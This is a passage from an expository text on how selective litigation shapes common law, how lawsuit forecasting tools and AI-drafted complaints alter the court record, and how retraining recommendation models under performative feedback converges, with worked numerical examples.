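The parties' choices can bias the sample further. Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi pointed out in 2003 that plaintiffs with borderline claims try to bring them before sympathetic judges. Depoorter and Rubin (2016) explain in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process* that those judges then get more chances to set precedents for plaintiffs than skeptical judges get to set them for defendants, and all later judges inherit these precedents. Settlement can push the law in the opposite direction. If careless doctors settle and careful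 ones fight, courts learn about medical practice mainly from doctors who did nothing wrong. Hylton (2005) shows in *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* that this can shift the law toward the better-informed side without any judge intending it.

### Biased judges against selective lawsuits

Rubin and Priest did not calculate where their process would end. *Legal Change* (Miceli, 2009) combines selective litigation with biased judges, and *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* (Miceli, 2008) has a fuller version that adds accidents and settlements. In that version, some states have strict liability, under which whoever causes an accident pays for it, and the others have no liability. Judges can change a state's rule only when a case goes to trial.

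Let δ be the share of judges who prefer no liability. Let n_S be the number of trials per encounter between a possible injurer and a possible victim under strict liability, and n_N the number under no liability. The mix of rules stops changing when as many states abandon strict liability as adopt it. The share of states with strict liability is then

θ = n_N(1 − δ) ÷ [n_N(1 − δ) + n_S δ]

If judges are evenly divided and no-liability rules go to trial three times as often, strict liability ends up in 75% of states. If three quarters of judges prefer no liability, the figure is 50%, and if nine tenths do, it is 25%. Neither rule disappears unless the judges are unanimous. The strength of precedent, meaning how often judges follow a rule they dislike, does not appear in the formula. For given trial rates, stronger precedent slows the changes in both directions equally and leads to the same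 mix. (It can still affect the mix in the fuller version by changing plaintiffs' odds, and therefore how many of them settle.)

The better rule may still lead to more trials. Strict liability encourages care and so prevents accidents, but it also gives each victim a better chance of winning, which makes settlement less likely. Suppose that victims' losses are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, that a trial costs each side $10,000, and that plaintiffs would win 60% of trials under strict liability and 40% under no liability, because some judges overturn that rule. In Miceli's model, two thirds of accidents then go to trial under strict liability and half under no liability. If 3% of encounters lead to an accident under strict liability and 3.6% under no liability, then 2% of encounters lead to a trial under strict liability and 1.8% under no liability.

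With evenly divided judges, only 47% of states would then end up with strict liability, although it is the more efficient rule. It saves $260 per encounter in accident losses and trial costs, while injurers spend at most $220 more on care, because the lower risk is worth no more than that to them. Miceli concludes that selection tends to favor efficiency, since a rule that causes more trials also costs more to run, but with these numbers selection favors the less efficient rule.

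### When test cases stop coming

A rule can also stay wrong because nobody does anything that would test it. *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran, 2018) models a series of firms whose production disturbs their neighbors. A firm must pay compensation if the harm outweighs the value of its activity, but the court is unsure how great the harm is. Earlier rulings have approved some levels of production and condemned others, but have not addressed the rest. The court learns when a firm produces at a level not yet ruled on and a case results.

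Suppose courts have allowed factories to run for eight hours a day and forbidden them to run for fourteen. A factory could earn an extra $5,000 by running for ten hours, but it sees a 50% chance of having to pay $12,000, so it stays at eight. Later factories make the same calculation, and no court ever rules on ten hours, even if the noise would have bothered nobody. A single ruling would settle the question for every later factory, but each firm in the model considers only its own profit, so none takes the risk. The law stops changing while some questions remain unanswered, and factories may produce too little. This is the legal version of a stable point, and it is why some people fear that forecasting software will freeze the law by discouraging unusual claims.

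Courts can reduce the uncertainty by ruling more broadly than a case requires. After a dispute about ten hours, for instance, a court might approve anything up to twelve. But a mistake about twelve hours could then become law before anyone has examined it. Parameswaran quotes US Supreme Court justices on both sides. Anthony Kennedy warned in 2010 that a broad ruling could affect later cases unpredictably, while Stephen Breyer objected in 2004 to proceeding piecemeal in a matter that affected tens of thousands of prosecutions.

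In *Learning the Law Together*, Cameron and Kornhauser (2023) get a more hopeful result. Their judge also learns a little from each case, and the law converges on the best rule, though the path depends on which cases arrive. It converges faster if people adapt to earlier rulings, because more of the disputes then bring new information. If factories chose their hours at random between 0 and 24, only a quarter of disputes would fall in the uncertain range from eight to fourteen. If none ran for more than fourteen, 43% would. Adaptation speeds up learning as long as some people still act in the uncertain range, but ends it when everybody stays out. The judge may also stop learning early if analyzing cases takes effort, because refining the rule eventually isn't worth it, and some cases then continue to get the wrong answer.

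Parties who care about later disputes may try to control what the court learns. In Parameswaran and Samuel (2025), *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants*, a clearer law usually helps defendants. Factories that are unsure whether running for ten hours is lawful stay at eight, which suits the neighbors. If one factory tries ten, the neighbors may settle or drop their claim, even if suing costs nothing, rather than risk a ruling that ten hours is lawful. A regulator with a long time horizon may hold back for the same reason, and look as though the industry had captured it.

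A factory that expects to operate for decades may instead run for ten hours in order to be sued, because a favorable ruling would be worth $5,000 again and again. Such a test case is a form of exploration, and the factory pays for it because it will benefit from the ruling long enough to recover the cost.

### Thirty-five years of one rule

These are theories, and few studies have tested them on actual rulings. Posner himself helped to carry out one of the tests. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, collected all the decisions they could find in which American state appeal courts considered the "economic loss rule" in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. There were 461. (A 2008 working paper by Niblett and colleagues counted 465.)

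The rule prevents people from suing for negligence when they have lost only money. A homeowner whose badly installed windows let in rain can sue the builder for breach of contract, but not for negligence unless the water damages something else, such as furniture. Niblett and colleagues think the rule is probably efficient where the two sides could have set their own terms in a contract. They chose to study construction partly because the industry is similar across states and its technology changed little, so an efficient rule should not have varied much by place or date.

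Courts made exceptions to the rule in 37% of the cases. Two thirds of these were exceptions that most states accept, such as fraud. The other 57 were idiosyncratic, meaning other courts had rejected them in similar cases. Both kinds became less common in the 1970s and 1980s, and by the mid-1990s courts applied idiosyncratic exceptions in only about 10% of cases. Niblett and colleagues say they would have concluded that the law had converged if they had written the paper then. Over the next decade, idiosyncratic exceptions became more common again. New York's courts made exceptions in 16% of cases, compared with 53% in California. Exceptions were becoming rarer in California but more common in Florida.

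The researchers read the rule directly from the opinions instead of inferring it from how often plaintiffs won, so they avoided the main difficulty with trial win rates. They did find that plaintiffs turned to fraud and misrepresentation as courts shut out negligence claims. This shift partly explains the later growth in widely accepted exceptions. It does not explain the idiosyncratic ones, which arose when courts adopted exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected.

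The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for disagreement between states. It comes from few cases, and the rise in idiosyncratic exceptions after 1995 is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The rise is somewhat clearer if one includes cases where a court accepted such an exception in principle but found it did not fit the facts. The search also missed many cases from the 1970s and 1980s that did not mention the rule by name, and plaintiffs probably did better in those.

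Still, the results are hard to reconcile with steady progress toward one efficient rule. Miceli's model of divided judges would fit a lasting mixture of rules, but it would fit a fall followed by a rise only if judges' preferences or trial rates changed over the period. There is some sign that courts learned, since states with more cases used idiosyncratic exceptions less, and courts used them less after a state's first ten decisions. But 76% of the idiosyncratic exceptions since 1997 came from states with ten or more cases in the sample, so experience did not eliminate them.

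### How far a court resembles a retrained model

Courts most resemble predictive models where cases are missing. A court has nothing to rule on when a mill fits a screen or a factory stays at eight hours, much as a lender has no repayment to record when it rejects an applicant.

A lender eventually sees whether a borrower repays, whatever the lender predicted, but a court's ruling is its own decision, and often no later event shows whether it was right. If judges treat earlier rulings as correct answers, they are learning partly from their own past opinions.

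But judges also have remedies that an automatic retraining process lacks. They give reasons, so a later judge can see that a ruling depended on the cost of screens in old buildings and decline to apply it to new ones. As the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski notes, courts also determine how other cases of the same kind should come out. A broad ruling can therefore settle questions that no dispute has raised, though the judges making it have to rely on argument instead of experience.

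In Hadfield's 2006 model, litigants pay for evidence and arguments that accumulate over time, so later judges make fewer mistakes. This works only if enough money is at stake to make good evidence worth buying, and Hadfield notes that litigants who set out to mislead the court can reduce the benefit.

American courts can also learn from each other. Colorado's courts allow homeowners to sue builders for negligence over purely financial losses, while Utah's courts have refused. A judge in either state could look to the other for the kinds of cases that the local rule keeps out of court. But access to each other's opinions did not bring the states into agreement, at least in the construction decisions.

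## Lawsuit forecasting tools trained on past judgments

Lawyers study earlier rulings to estimate how a new case will end, and software can now do part of this work statistically. Some tools estimate how likely a particular judge is to grant a motion (a formal request for a ruling, such as dismissal of the case). Others forecast who will win, how long the case will last or what it will cost. As early as the 1970s, two researchers forecast the outcomes of Canadian tax disputes over real estate from the most similar past cases. Lawyers use forecasts to decide which clients to take, where to sue and what settlement to accept, and each of those decisions affects which judgments the next version of the tool can learn from.

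### What the court record leaves out

Most tools learn from dockets, the courts' running lists of what happened in each case, and from the documents attached to them. American federal courts publish theirs through PACER, an online system that charges for each document. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, calculate that three documents from each of 20,000 cases would cost about $90,000, and they cite an estimate of up to $1 billion for the whole archive. Commercial research services have built their own collections, but these are incomplete and inconsistent with each other. For example, counts of one kind of patent ruling by a single Texas judge range from nine to 32, depending on the product.

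Buying every document would not fill the main gap, because parties usually keep settlement terms confidential and the docket often shows only that the plaintiff voluntarily dismissed the case. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) reports that about half of injury claims by people with lawyers end before anyone files a lawsuit. Insurers, large companies and big law firms know how their own claims ended, so they can train tools on settlements that outsiders cannot see.

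Many published results also overstate how accurately judgments can be forecast. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) discusses a review by Medvedeva and colleagues, who found that the vast majority of papers claiming to predict judgments did not really try to. Many used the text of the judgment itself, including the verdict. The few models that made real forecasts were much less accurate.

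### Settlement as a third outcome

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used 102,721 civil cases, with 835,190 filings and orders, to forecast how lawsuits end. The cases were filed between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts in 12 American states. At each document, their model estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, using only what was on file by then and how earlier cases had ended. They fitted the model to the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. The most useful features were plaintiffs' win rates in the past cases with the most similar documents.

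The model's top-rated outcome was correct for 61% of documents, whereas always guessing settlement would have been correct for 45%. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance were right 95% to 97% of the time, but only one document in twenty received such a forecast.

Settled cases stay in the data because settlement is one of the three outcomes, but their label doesn't show who would have won in court. If the model gives a case a 60% chance of settling, a 10% chance of a plaintiff win and a 30% chance of a plaintiff loss, plaintiffs should win a quarter of similar cases that courts decide. They might have won a much larger or smaller share of the similar cases that settled if courts had decided those too.

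Some of the labels are also wrong. Lera and colleagues coded 44% of cases as plaintiff losses, 22% as wins and 34% as settlements, but they counted a settlement as a loss if the docket recorded only a dismissal. By their labels, plaintiffs won a third of the cases that courts decided. If a quarter of the recorded losses were settlements, plaintiffs won 40% of decided cases.

The researchers measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the three outcomes. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. About a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third among the least predictable documents. Under Priest and Klein's theory, clear cases should settle most often.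 Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are never really contested, because the defendant doesn't respond or a judge dismisses a weak claim.

They also point out that the measure itself produces part of this pattern. The most confident forecasts are mostly of wins and losses, so few settlements can appear at that end. At the other end, forecasts give all three outcomes an equal chance, and if such forecasts are accurate on average, a third of those cases will settle whatever the parties' reasons. Entropy can also be the same for very different disputes. It is 0.69 for a case with an excellent claim that is equally likely to settle or end in a plaintiff win, and also for a case that is certain to reach judgment and that either side is equally likely to win. The peak in settlements is therefore weak evidence for or against any theory of selection. Lera and colleagues propose a better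 test, which uses a measure based only on the odds of winning against losing.

In the timing results, average entropy rose from 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, but it stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 among cases of the same final length. The average rose because the more predictable cases ended sooner, not because individual cases became less predictable as they went on. A tool that learned only from long-running cases would therefore learn mostly from cases that are hard to predict.

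### Two courts and one forecast

Engstrom and Gelbach give two reasons a forecast may fail even with plentiful data. First, the cases with a recorded ruling were a selected group before anybody used the tool, for the reasons Priest and Klein gave. Second, people change their behavior once they use the tool, so the patterns it learned may no longer hold. Economists call the second problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that statistical patterns in an economy can break down when a new policy gives people reason to act differently.

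Engstrom and Gelbach give an example with two courts of about the same size. Either court could hear any of the injury claims in question, and at first each case is heard more or less where the plaintiff lives. Defendants then learn from a forecasting tool that judges grant 60% of motions to dismiss such claims in Court A and only 20% in Court B. Every defendant in B asks to move to A, while those already in A stay. Engstrom and Gelbach note that A's rate will stay three times as high as B's only if the arriving cases resemble those A already heard.

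They don't calculate the new rate, but we can do so with invented numbers. Suppose each court starts with 100 cases a year, A dismisses 60% and B dismisses 20%, and every defendant in B successfully requests a move to A. If A's judges are stricter and would dismiss 60% of any group of claims, they now dismiss 120 of 200, and the rate stays at 60%. If the judges in both courts are equally strict and B's plaintiffs had better claims, A dismisses 60 of its own cases and 20 of the new ones. Its rate falls to 40%, and the defendants who moved have gained nothing. If both explanations are partly true, and A would dismiss 40% of the cases from B, its rate falls to 50%.

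Retraining might not reveal the mistake. Court B no longer hears these claims, so its recorded dismissal rate stays at 20%. If the two courts' judges are equally strict, a retrained tool would compare 40% in A with 20% in B and keep recommending A. Further retraining would not change this advice, even though it is worthless. But the move also produces new evidence, because A's judges have now ruled on 100 claims of the kind that B used to hear. A developer who recorded where each case began would see that A dismissed 20% of these claims, as B had.

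Plaintiffs can respond too. If A's judges really are stricter, people with weak claims may stop suing. A's dismissal rate would then fall even though its judges had not changed.

In another of Engstrom and Gelbach's examples, litigants who want a quick decision crowd into the court that a tool identifies as fast, which slows the court down and makes the forecast wrong. Suppose cases take 10 months in one court and 14 in another, and litigants switch until both take 12. A refitted tool would then correctly forecast 12 months for both, and nobody would have a reason to switch. Engstrom and Gelbach suggest that legal forecasting might reach this kind of equilibrium, in which predictions come true partly because people act on them, as long as no large shock disturbs it. The alternative is to model how litigants will respond to a forecast, but such models need assumptions that are hard to check,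 and forecasting companies rarely build them. None of the studies named here tracks a legal tool through retraining, so it is unknown whether real tools reach such an equilibrium.

### When both sides consult the tool

In Priest and Klein's model, the number of trials falls roughly in proportion to the parties' errors. If a tool cut both sides' errors by three quarters, a court that produced 400 verdicts a year would produce about 100, and the margin of error on the plaintiffs' win rate would rise from about 5 percentage points to about 10. The remaining verdicts would come from closer cases, which are harder to predict. The tool's measured accuracy could therefore fall from one version to the next because its users had settled the disputes it forecast well.

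Lera and colleagues agree that forecasts open to both sides could bring earlier settlements. But adding detailed information about the facts, similar cases, judges and lawyers raised their model's accuracy only from 58% to 61%. Nearly all of the improvement was in cases that were already fairly predictable, and the detailed model did no better than the simple one on the hardest cases. If the disputes that now reach trial are mostly hard ones, a shared tool might prevent fewer trials than the theory implies.

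A shared forecast can prevent a trial even when it is wrong, because both sides still agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning. If they settle, there is no judgment that could contradict the forecast. Take the earlier dispute over $90,000, in which a trial would cost each side $20,000 and a settlement $5,000. If the plaintiff's true chance is 50%, any payment from $30,000 to $60,000 suits both sides. If both trust a forecast of 70%, the range becomes $48,000 to $78,000, and a settlement at the midpoint rises from $45,000 to $63,000.

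### When only one side has it

The tools trained on private settlements belong mostly to companies that repeatedly face the same kind of claim. Engstrom describes software that Walmart reportedly developed with a law firm and a technology company for employment disputes and accidents in its stores. It forecasts the result of each case and the cost of fighting it, partly from who the plaintiff's lawyer is. A company with such a forecast can settle the strong claims early and take the weak ones to judgment, which Engstrom calls "litigation of losers".

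The public record then becomes more favorable to defendants than the full set of claims would justify, as it does when careless doctors settle and careful ones fight. If plaintiffs' lawyers trained a tool on that record, it would be too pessimistic, and clients who trusted it would accept smaller settlements. Damages can also fall, because judges in many states assess whether an award is reasonable by comparing it with past awards. This is more a prediction than a finding. The share of federal civil judgments won by plaintiffs did fall, from 70% in 1985 to about 40% or less in recent decades, but Engstrom lists many other possible causes, including changes in the law and in the kinds of cases people bring.

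The evidence about payments is more direct. Most large American car insurers have used a program called Colossus, which turns an adjuster's answers about an injury into a recommended settlement range. A review by the consulting firm McKinsey found that Allstate's payments fell by around 20% on claims that went through Colossus. Part of the fall may have come from catching inflated claims. Critics allege that some insurers also left large settlements and verdicts out of the data or lowered the program's recommendations.

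If an insurer refitted such a program to its own reduced payments, the cuts could compound. After a 20% cut, an injury once worth $20,000 would bring an offer of $16,000. If claimants accepted, the next 20% cut would start from $16,000 and bring the offer down to $12,800. Engstrom doesn't report that any insurer has done this. Trials would be the natural check, but they are rarely profitable. The median jury award in a car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which would have earned the plaintiff's lawyer about $5,500.

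### Claims that no lawyer takes

Some disputes may never reach a court because a forecast discourages lawyers from pursuing them. In *Elisa B. v. Superior Court* (2005), the California Supreme Court considered whether Elisa B. owed child support for twins whom her former partner, Emily B., had conceived by artificial insemination while they were a couple. The governing statute referred to a mother and a father, and no California court had ruled on such a case. The judges reasoned from earlier disputes about who counted as a child's parent, including one about a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son. They concluded that Elisa was a parent and had to pay.

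A modern language model might well find the same analogies. But a forecast based on the outcomes of similar claims would have had no winning case of this kind to draw on. A lawyer who screened clients by their forecast odds of winning would probably have turned Emily away, and without a ruling, the next person in her position would have received the same low forecast. In fact, the county brought the case, and public lawyers have reasons other than profit for taking one. Even without such software, some American employment lawyers were already turning from discrimination cases to unpaid wage cases, which are easier to prove. A forecasting tool could make lawyers more uniform in avoiding difficult claims.

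Better forecasts could also have the opposite effect and lead lawyers to take more novel claims. Lawyers who are paid only when they win hold a portfolio of cases, and better forecasts would make the rest of that portfolio safer. Suppose each case costs a lawyer $20,000 to pursue and brings a $60,000 fee if it succeeds. A case with an 80% chance of success earns $28,000 on average, while a novel claim with a 10% chance loses $14,000 on average. The profit from one safe case could therefore cover the losses on two novel ones.

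A lawyer who can afford a novel claim but is interested only in profit would take it for the later cases a win could bring. If winning would bring five later cases as good as the safe one, those would be worth $140,000, and a 10% chance of that exactly covers the loss. The same calculation leads a long-lived factory to invite a test case, but the lawyer also risks losing the later cases to rivals. Gregg Shavitz, a Florida injury lawyer, found such an opportunity when he discovered by accident that his clients were owed overtime pay, and he built one of the country's busiest wage practices on such claims. Software might find neglected claims like these sooner, provided that enough of them had already reached court to leave a pattern. Nobody has yet measured whether forecasting tools have made it easier or harder for people with unusual claims to find a lawyer.

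### Lawsuits written with AI

Language models are also changing the record by helping people sue without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11% of these cases had a party without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, and the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 by May. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs, and most of it was in areas where people already often represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure. Shah and Levy also ran a detector of AI-written text on 1,600 complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. In 800 checks on complaints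 from before AI writing tools were available, it raised one false alarm.

The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, who says rising consumer debt and defaults are another possible cause. Filings by people without lawyers also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the last deep recession. But in 2025 they were 79% above the long-run average. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who received a fee waiver for people unable to pay fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If hardship were the main cause, we would expect that share to have risen.

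Cohen-Sasson also compared complaints whose style suggested AI drafting with others written without a lawyer in the same period. The AI-style complaints had more legal citations, a median of 6.0 per thousand words against 4.4, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Too few cases reached a clear judgment to tell whether the two groups won at different rates.

The difference in dismissals may have little to do with the drafting. People who filed AI-style complaints were more often suing for the first time, at least within the sample. Their cases were also likely to be newer, because the AI style became more common each year. Only finished cases have an outcome, and the new cases that have already finished include an unusually large share of quick dismissals. Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases from before and after the tools arrived and found little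 change in the quality of the cases.

Some of these plaintiffs would once have been missing from the court record, so the record may now cover a wider range of disputes. But judges often dismiss such cases early, and an early dismissal is weak evidence about whether the plaintiff had been wronged. The features of a complaint may also predict outcomes differently now. A model fitted to older cases might have learned to associate many citations with a well-prepared plaintiff, and it would then overestimate the chances of complaints that a language model had filled with citations. Lera and colleagues' cases were all filed by the end of 2022, so their 61% accuracy was measured on lawsuits that began before this change.

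## Video recommendation: what repeated retraining converges to

A video platform predicts how long a visitor would watch each video and puts the videos with the longest predicted times in the best places on the page. Visitors mostly watch what they find there, so a high prediction increases the watch time that the platform later records and uses to refit its model. Unlike a settled lawsuit, a promoted video gets a true label, because somebody did watch it for six minutes, but some of that time was due to the promotion. Computer scientists have worked out much about where this loop leads, first in simulations and since 2020 in a general theory.

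### Stable models and optimal models

In Perdomo and colleagues' theory, θ stands for a model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. They call D the distribution map. It covers every way in which a model might change the data, including who visits, what they see and how long they watch. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a case z. Retraining chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

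θₜ₊₁ = arg min_θ E_{z∼D(θₜ)} ℓ(z; θ)

Here E means the average, and arg min means the θ that makes the average smallest. At a stable point, retraining returns the model already in use. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss of any model when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

stable: θ_S = arg min_θ E_{z∼D(θ_S)} ℓ(z; θ)

optimal: θ_O = arg min_θ E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

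The stable model performs best on the data that its own use produces, whereas finding the optimal model requires comparing how well each model performs on the data that model would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use an example about a biased coin, restated here for videos, to show that the two can differ. Suppose half of all videos are strong and half are weak. Without promotion, 70% of visitors would finish a strong video and 30% a weak one. The share who finish rises by a fifth of a point for each percentage point the prediction is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below. A model that predicts 75% for strong videos and 25% for weak ones is stable, because 70% plus a fifth of 25 points is 75%. Its average squared error is 0.188.

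A model that predicts 83% and 17% has a lower error on its own data, 0.183, even though its predictions are too extreme. The error is lower because the model pushes the true shares to 77% and 23%, and lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. But the model is not stable, because a refit would move its predictions to 77% and 23%, and further refits would bring them back to 75% and 25%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which fits a model to people as they are, and steering, which moves people toward behavior the model predicts well. A platform that cared only about prediction error would have a reason to steer. "Optimal" here means only that prediction error is as low as possible, so an optimal model may be bad for viewers.

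Stable and optimal models can also coincide. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about travel times. Suppose a route usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and every minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to remove half a minute of actual delay. If the forecast for rainy days is 38 minutes, the 8 minutes of forecast delay remove 4 minutes of actual delay and the trip does take 38 minutes, so the forecast is both stable and optimal.

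### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model if

εβ/γ < 1

where ε is sensitivity, β is smoothness and γ is curvature.

Sensitivity is how much the data change when the model changes. If the sensitivity is ε and the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The difference here is the "earth mover's distance", the average distance the cases in one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other. Sensitivity is low if a slightly different model would put nearly the same videos in nearly the same places.

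Smoothness and curvature describe the fitting. The average loss is like the height of a bowl, with the best-fitting model at the bottom. Smoothness limits how much the bowl's slope changes when the data change. If every case moves by one unit, the slope at any point changes by at most β. Curvature is how steeply the sides rise. A given change in slope moves the bottom only a little in a steep bowl, but can move it a long way in a shallow one.

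So if the deployed model changes by d, the data change by at most εd, the slope by at most βεd, and the refitted model by at most βεd/γ. When βε/γ is 0.5, each refit at least halves the distance to the stable point, and ten refits cut it to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

Perdomo and colleagues found an example in which retraining never converges for each condition they removed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same threshold for gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps instead of refitting it. Above the threshold, retraining may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

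Low sensitivity is the condition real systems are most likely to violate. If a home page has ten places, a tiny change in a prediction can move a video from tenth to eleventh, and off the page. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumptions limiting a model's influence "patently false in practice", largely because so many decisions use cut-offs.

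Retraining can fail to converge when decisions depend on a cut-off. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. In an extreme version, the students in each year are all alike, the school helps them if the forecast is below 50%, and they graduate only if they get help. A forecast of 100% leads to no help and no graduates. A model refitted to that year predicts 0%, so everyone gets help and graduates, and the next forecast is 100% again. No forecast is stable, and if the model is always retrained on the latest year, its forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

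### Stability for any distribution map

One can avoid this problem by accepting a looser kind of stability. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study online algorithms, which update a model whenever new data arrive. An algorithm's regret is its total loss so far minus the total loss that the best fixed model would have had on the same data. For many common algorithms, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks toward zero.

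Farina and Perdomo proved that any such algorithm leads to stability, however strong or abrupt the model's influence is. The latest model may still be changing, but a mixture of all the models the algorithm has produced, with one picked at random for each prediction, is stable. This means that on the data the mixture produces, no single model would have an average loss lower than the mixture's by more than the regret per round.

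In the school example, suppose the model's owner refits it to all past years instead of only the latest one. Starting at 100%, the forecasts are 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on, approaching 50%. Years with no graduates alternate with years in which everyone graduates. No constant forecast would fit that record better than 50%, so the school has no reason to switch to one. But a forecast near 50% is wrong by about 50 points every year. Farina and Perdomo also cite earlier examples in which the stable models have the highest loss of all on the data they produce.

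The same proof covers cases where people respond to the whole history of models. Farina and Perdomo mention music platforms, where what someone plays today depends on years of recommended playlists.

The mixture may need very many models, which is impractical when a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo's other paper reduces the number of releases to roughly d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the remaining margin. With 10 parameters and a margin of 0.01, that is about 46 releases, compared with about 10,000 for ordinary gradient descent (both figures ignore constant factors). If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in this mixture gives a single stable model. If it is well above 1, finding a single stable model is computationally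 hard in general, even when one exists.

### A signal that does not depend on the model

These results say little about what a stable model has learned. It might reflect how good the videos are, or mostly the platform's own past choices. Hardt answers this for a simple kind of influence. He assumes that part of the outcome stays the same whatever the model predicts, and calls that part the stable signal. For a video, it could be quality. If the platform predicts a watch time of f, the average watch time is

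a × (stable signal) + b × f

where b is the strength of the feedback.

The number that minimizes squared error is the average, so a refit sets the new prediction for each video to its latest average watch time. Suppose the signal is 1 minute, a = 1 and b = 0.5. Starting from a prediction of 0, visitors watch for 1 minute, so the next prediction is 1. They then watch for 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 minutes, and after that for 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. The predictions approach 2, where 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. This final prediction is exactly right, though half the watch time it predicts comes from the promotion. In general, the predictions approach a/(1 − b) times the signal.

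If b is 1.5, each minute of predicted watch time adds more than a minute of actual watch time, and the predictions grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. The platform minimizes (f − watch time)² + δf² instead of squared error alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = (average watch time)/(1 + δ), so the rule for retraining becomes

new prediction = (a × signal + b × old prediction)/(1 + δ)

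This converges whenever b is between zero and 1 + δ, and the limit is a/(1 + δ − b) times the signal. With b = 1.5 and a penalty of δ = 1, the limit is again 2.

| Refits | b = 0.5, no penalty | b = 1.5, no penalty | b = 1.5, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 | 1.37 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2 |

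Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty keeps the feedback under control but makes the predictions less accurate. When the penalized model predicts 2 minutes, visitors watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes. A video with twice the signal would get a prediction of 4 minutes and an actual watch time of 8, so the platform would still rank the two correctly. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers.

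A platform that needs only a ranking can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Suppose two videos have signals of 0.8 and 0.6, but the platform starts with the predictions reversed, at 0.6 and 0.8. Let a = 1 and b = 9, so that about nine tenths of watch time comes from the platform's own predictions. With rescaling, the seventh refit puts the better video first, and later refits approach the true proportions. Without rescaling or a penalty, the predictions grow about ninefold each round and the worse video stays ahead forever. When feedback is this strong, retraining therefore needs rescaling or a penalty to uncover quality.

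### Measuring the feedback

The platform can calculate b from two refits. In the first column of the table, the prediction rises by 1 and then by 0.5, and the ratio of the second change to the first is b. The signal cancels out because it contributes equally to both refits. With a penalty, b is the ratio multiplied by 1 + δ. In the last column, the changes are 0.5 and 0.375, so the ratio is 0.75 and b is twice that, or 1.5. Once the platform knows b, it can work out how much watch time the signal accounts for and calculate the stable point without further refits.

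This is useful because a platform usually needs an experiment to separate a video's appeal from the effect of promoting it. But the calculation assumes that nothing else changes between refits. Suppose a news event raises the signal from 1 to 1.2 after the first refit. The second prediction will be 1.7, so the successive changes in the prediction will be 1 and 0.7, and the platform will estimate b as 0.7 when it is 0.5. It will then expect predictions to settle at 3.3, but they will settle at 2.4.

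The formula also assumes that watch time rises in proportion to the prediction. Hardt extends it to some curved responses, but on a home page with ten places, watch time may jump when a video gains or loses a place. The theorem is strong evidence that a model can still learn something real under heavy feedback. Determining how closely any actual platform follows the formula would require data from that platform.

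### Equal videos with unequal results

Feedback may be stronger for some videos than for others. Suppose a platform promotes predicted hits in English more aggressively than predicted hits in Welsh, so that b is 0.5 for English videos and 0.2 for Welsh ones. An English and a Welsh video that both have a signal of 1 start with equal predictions, and after one refit both predictions are 1. After two, the predictions are 1.5 and 1.2, and they settle at 2 and 1.25.

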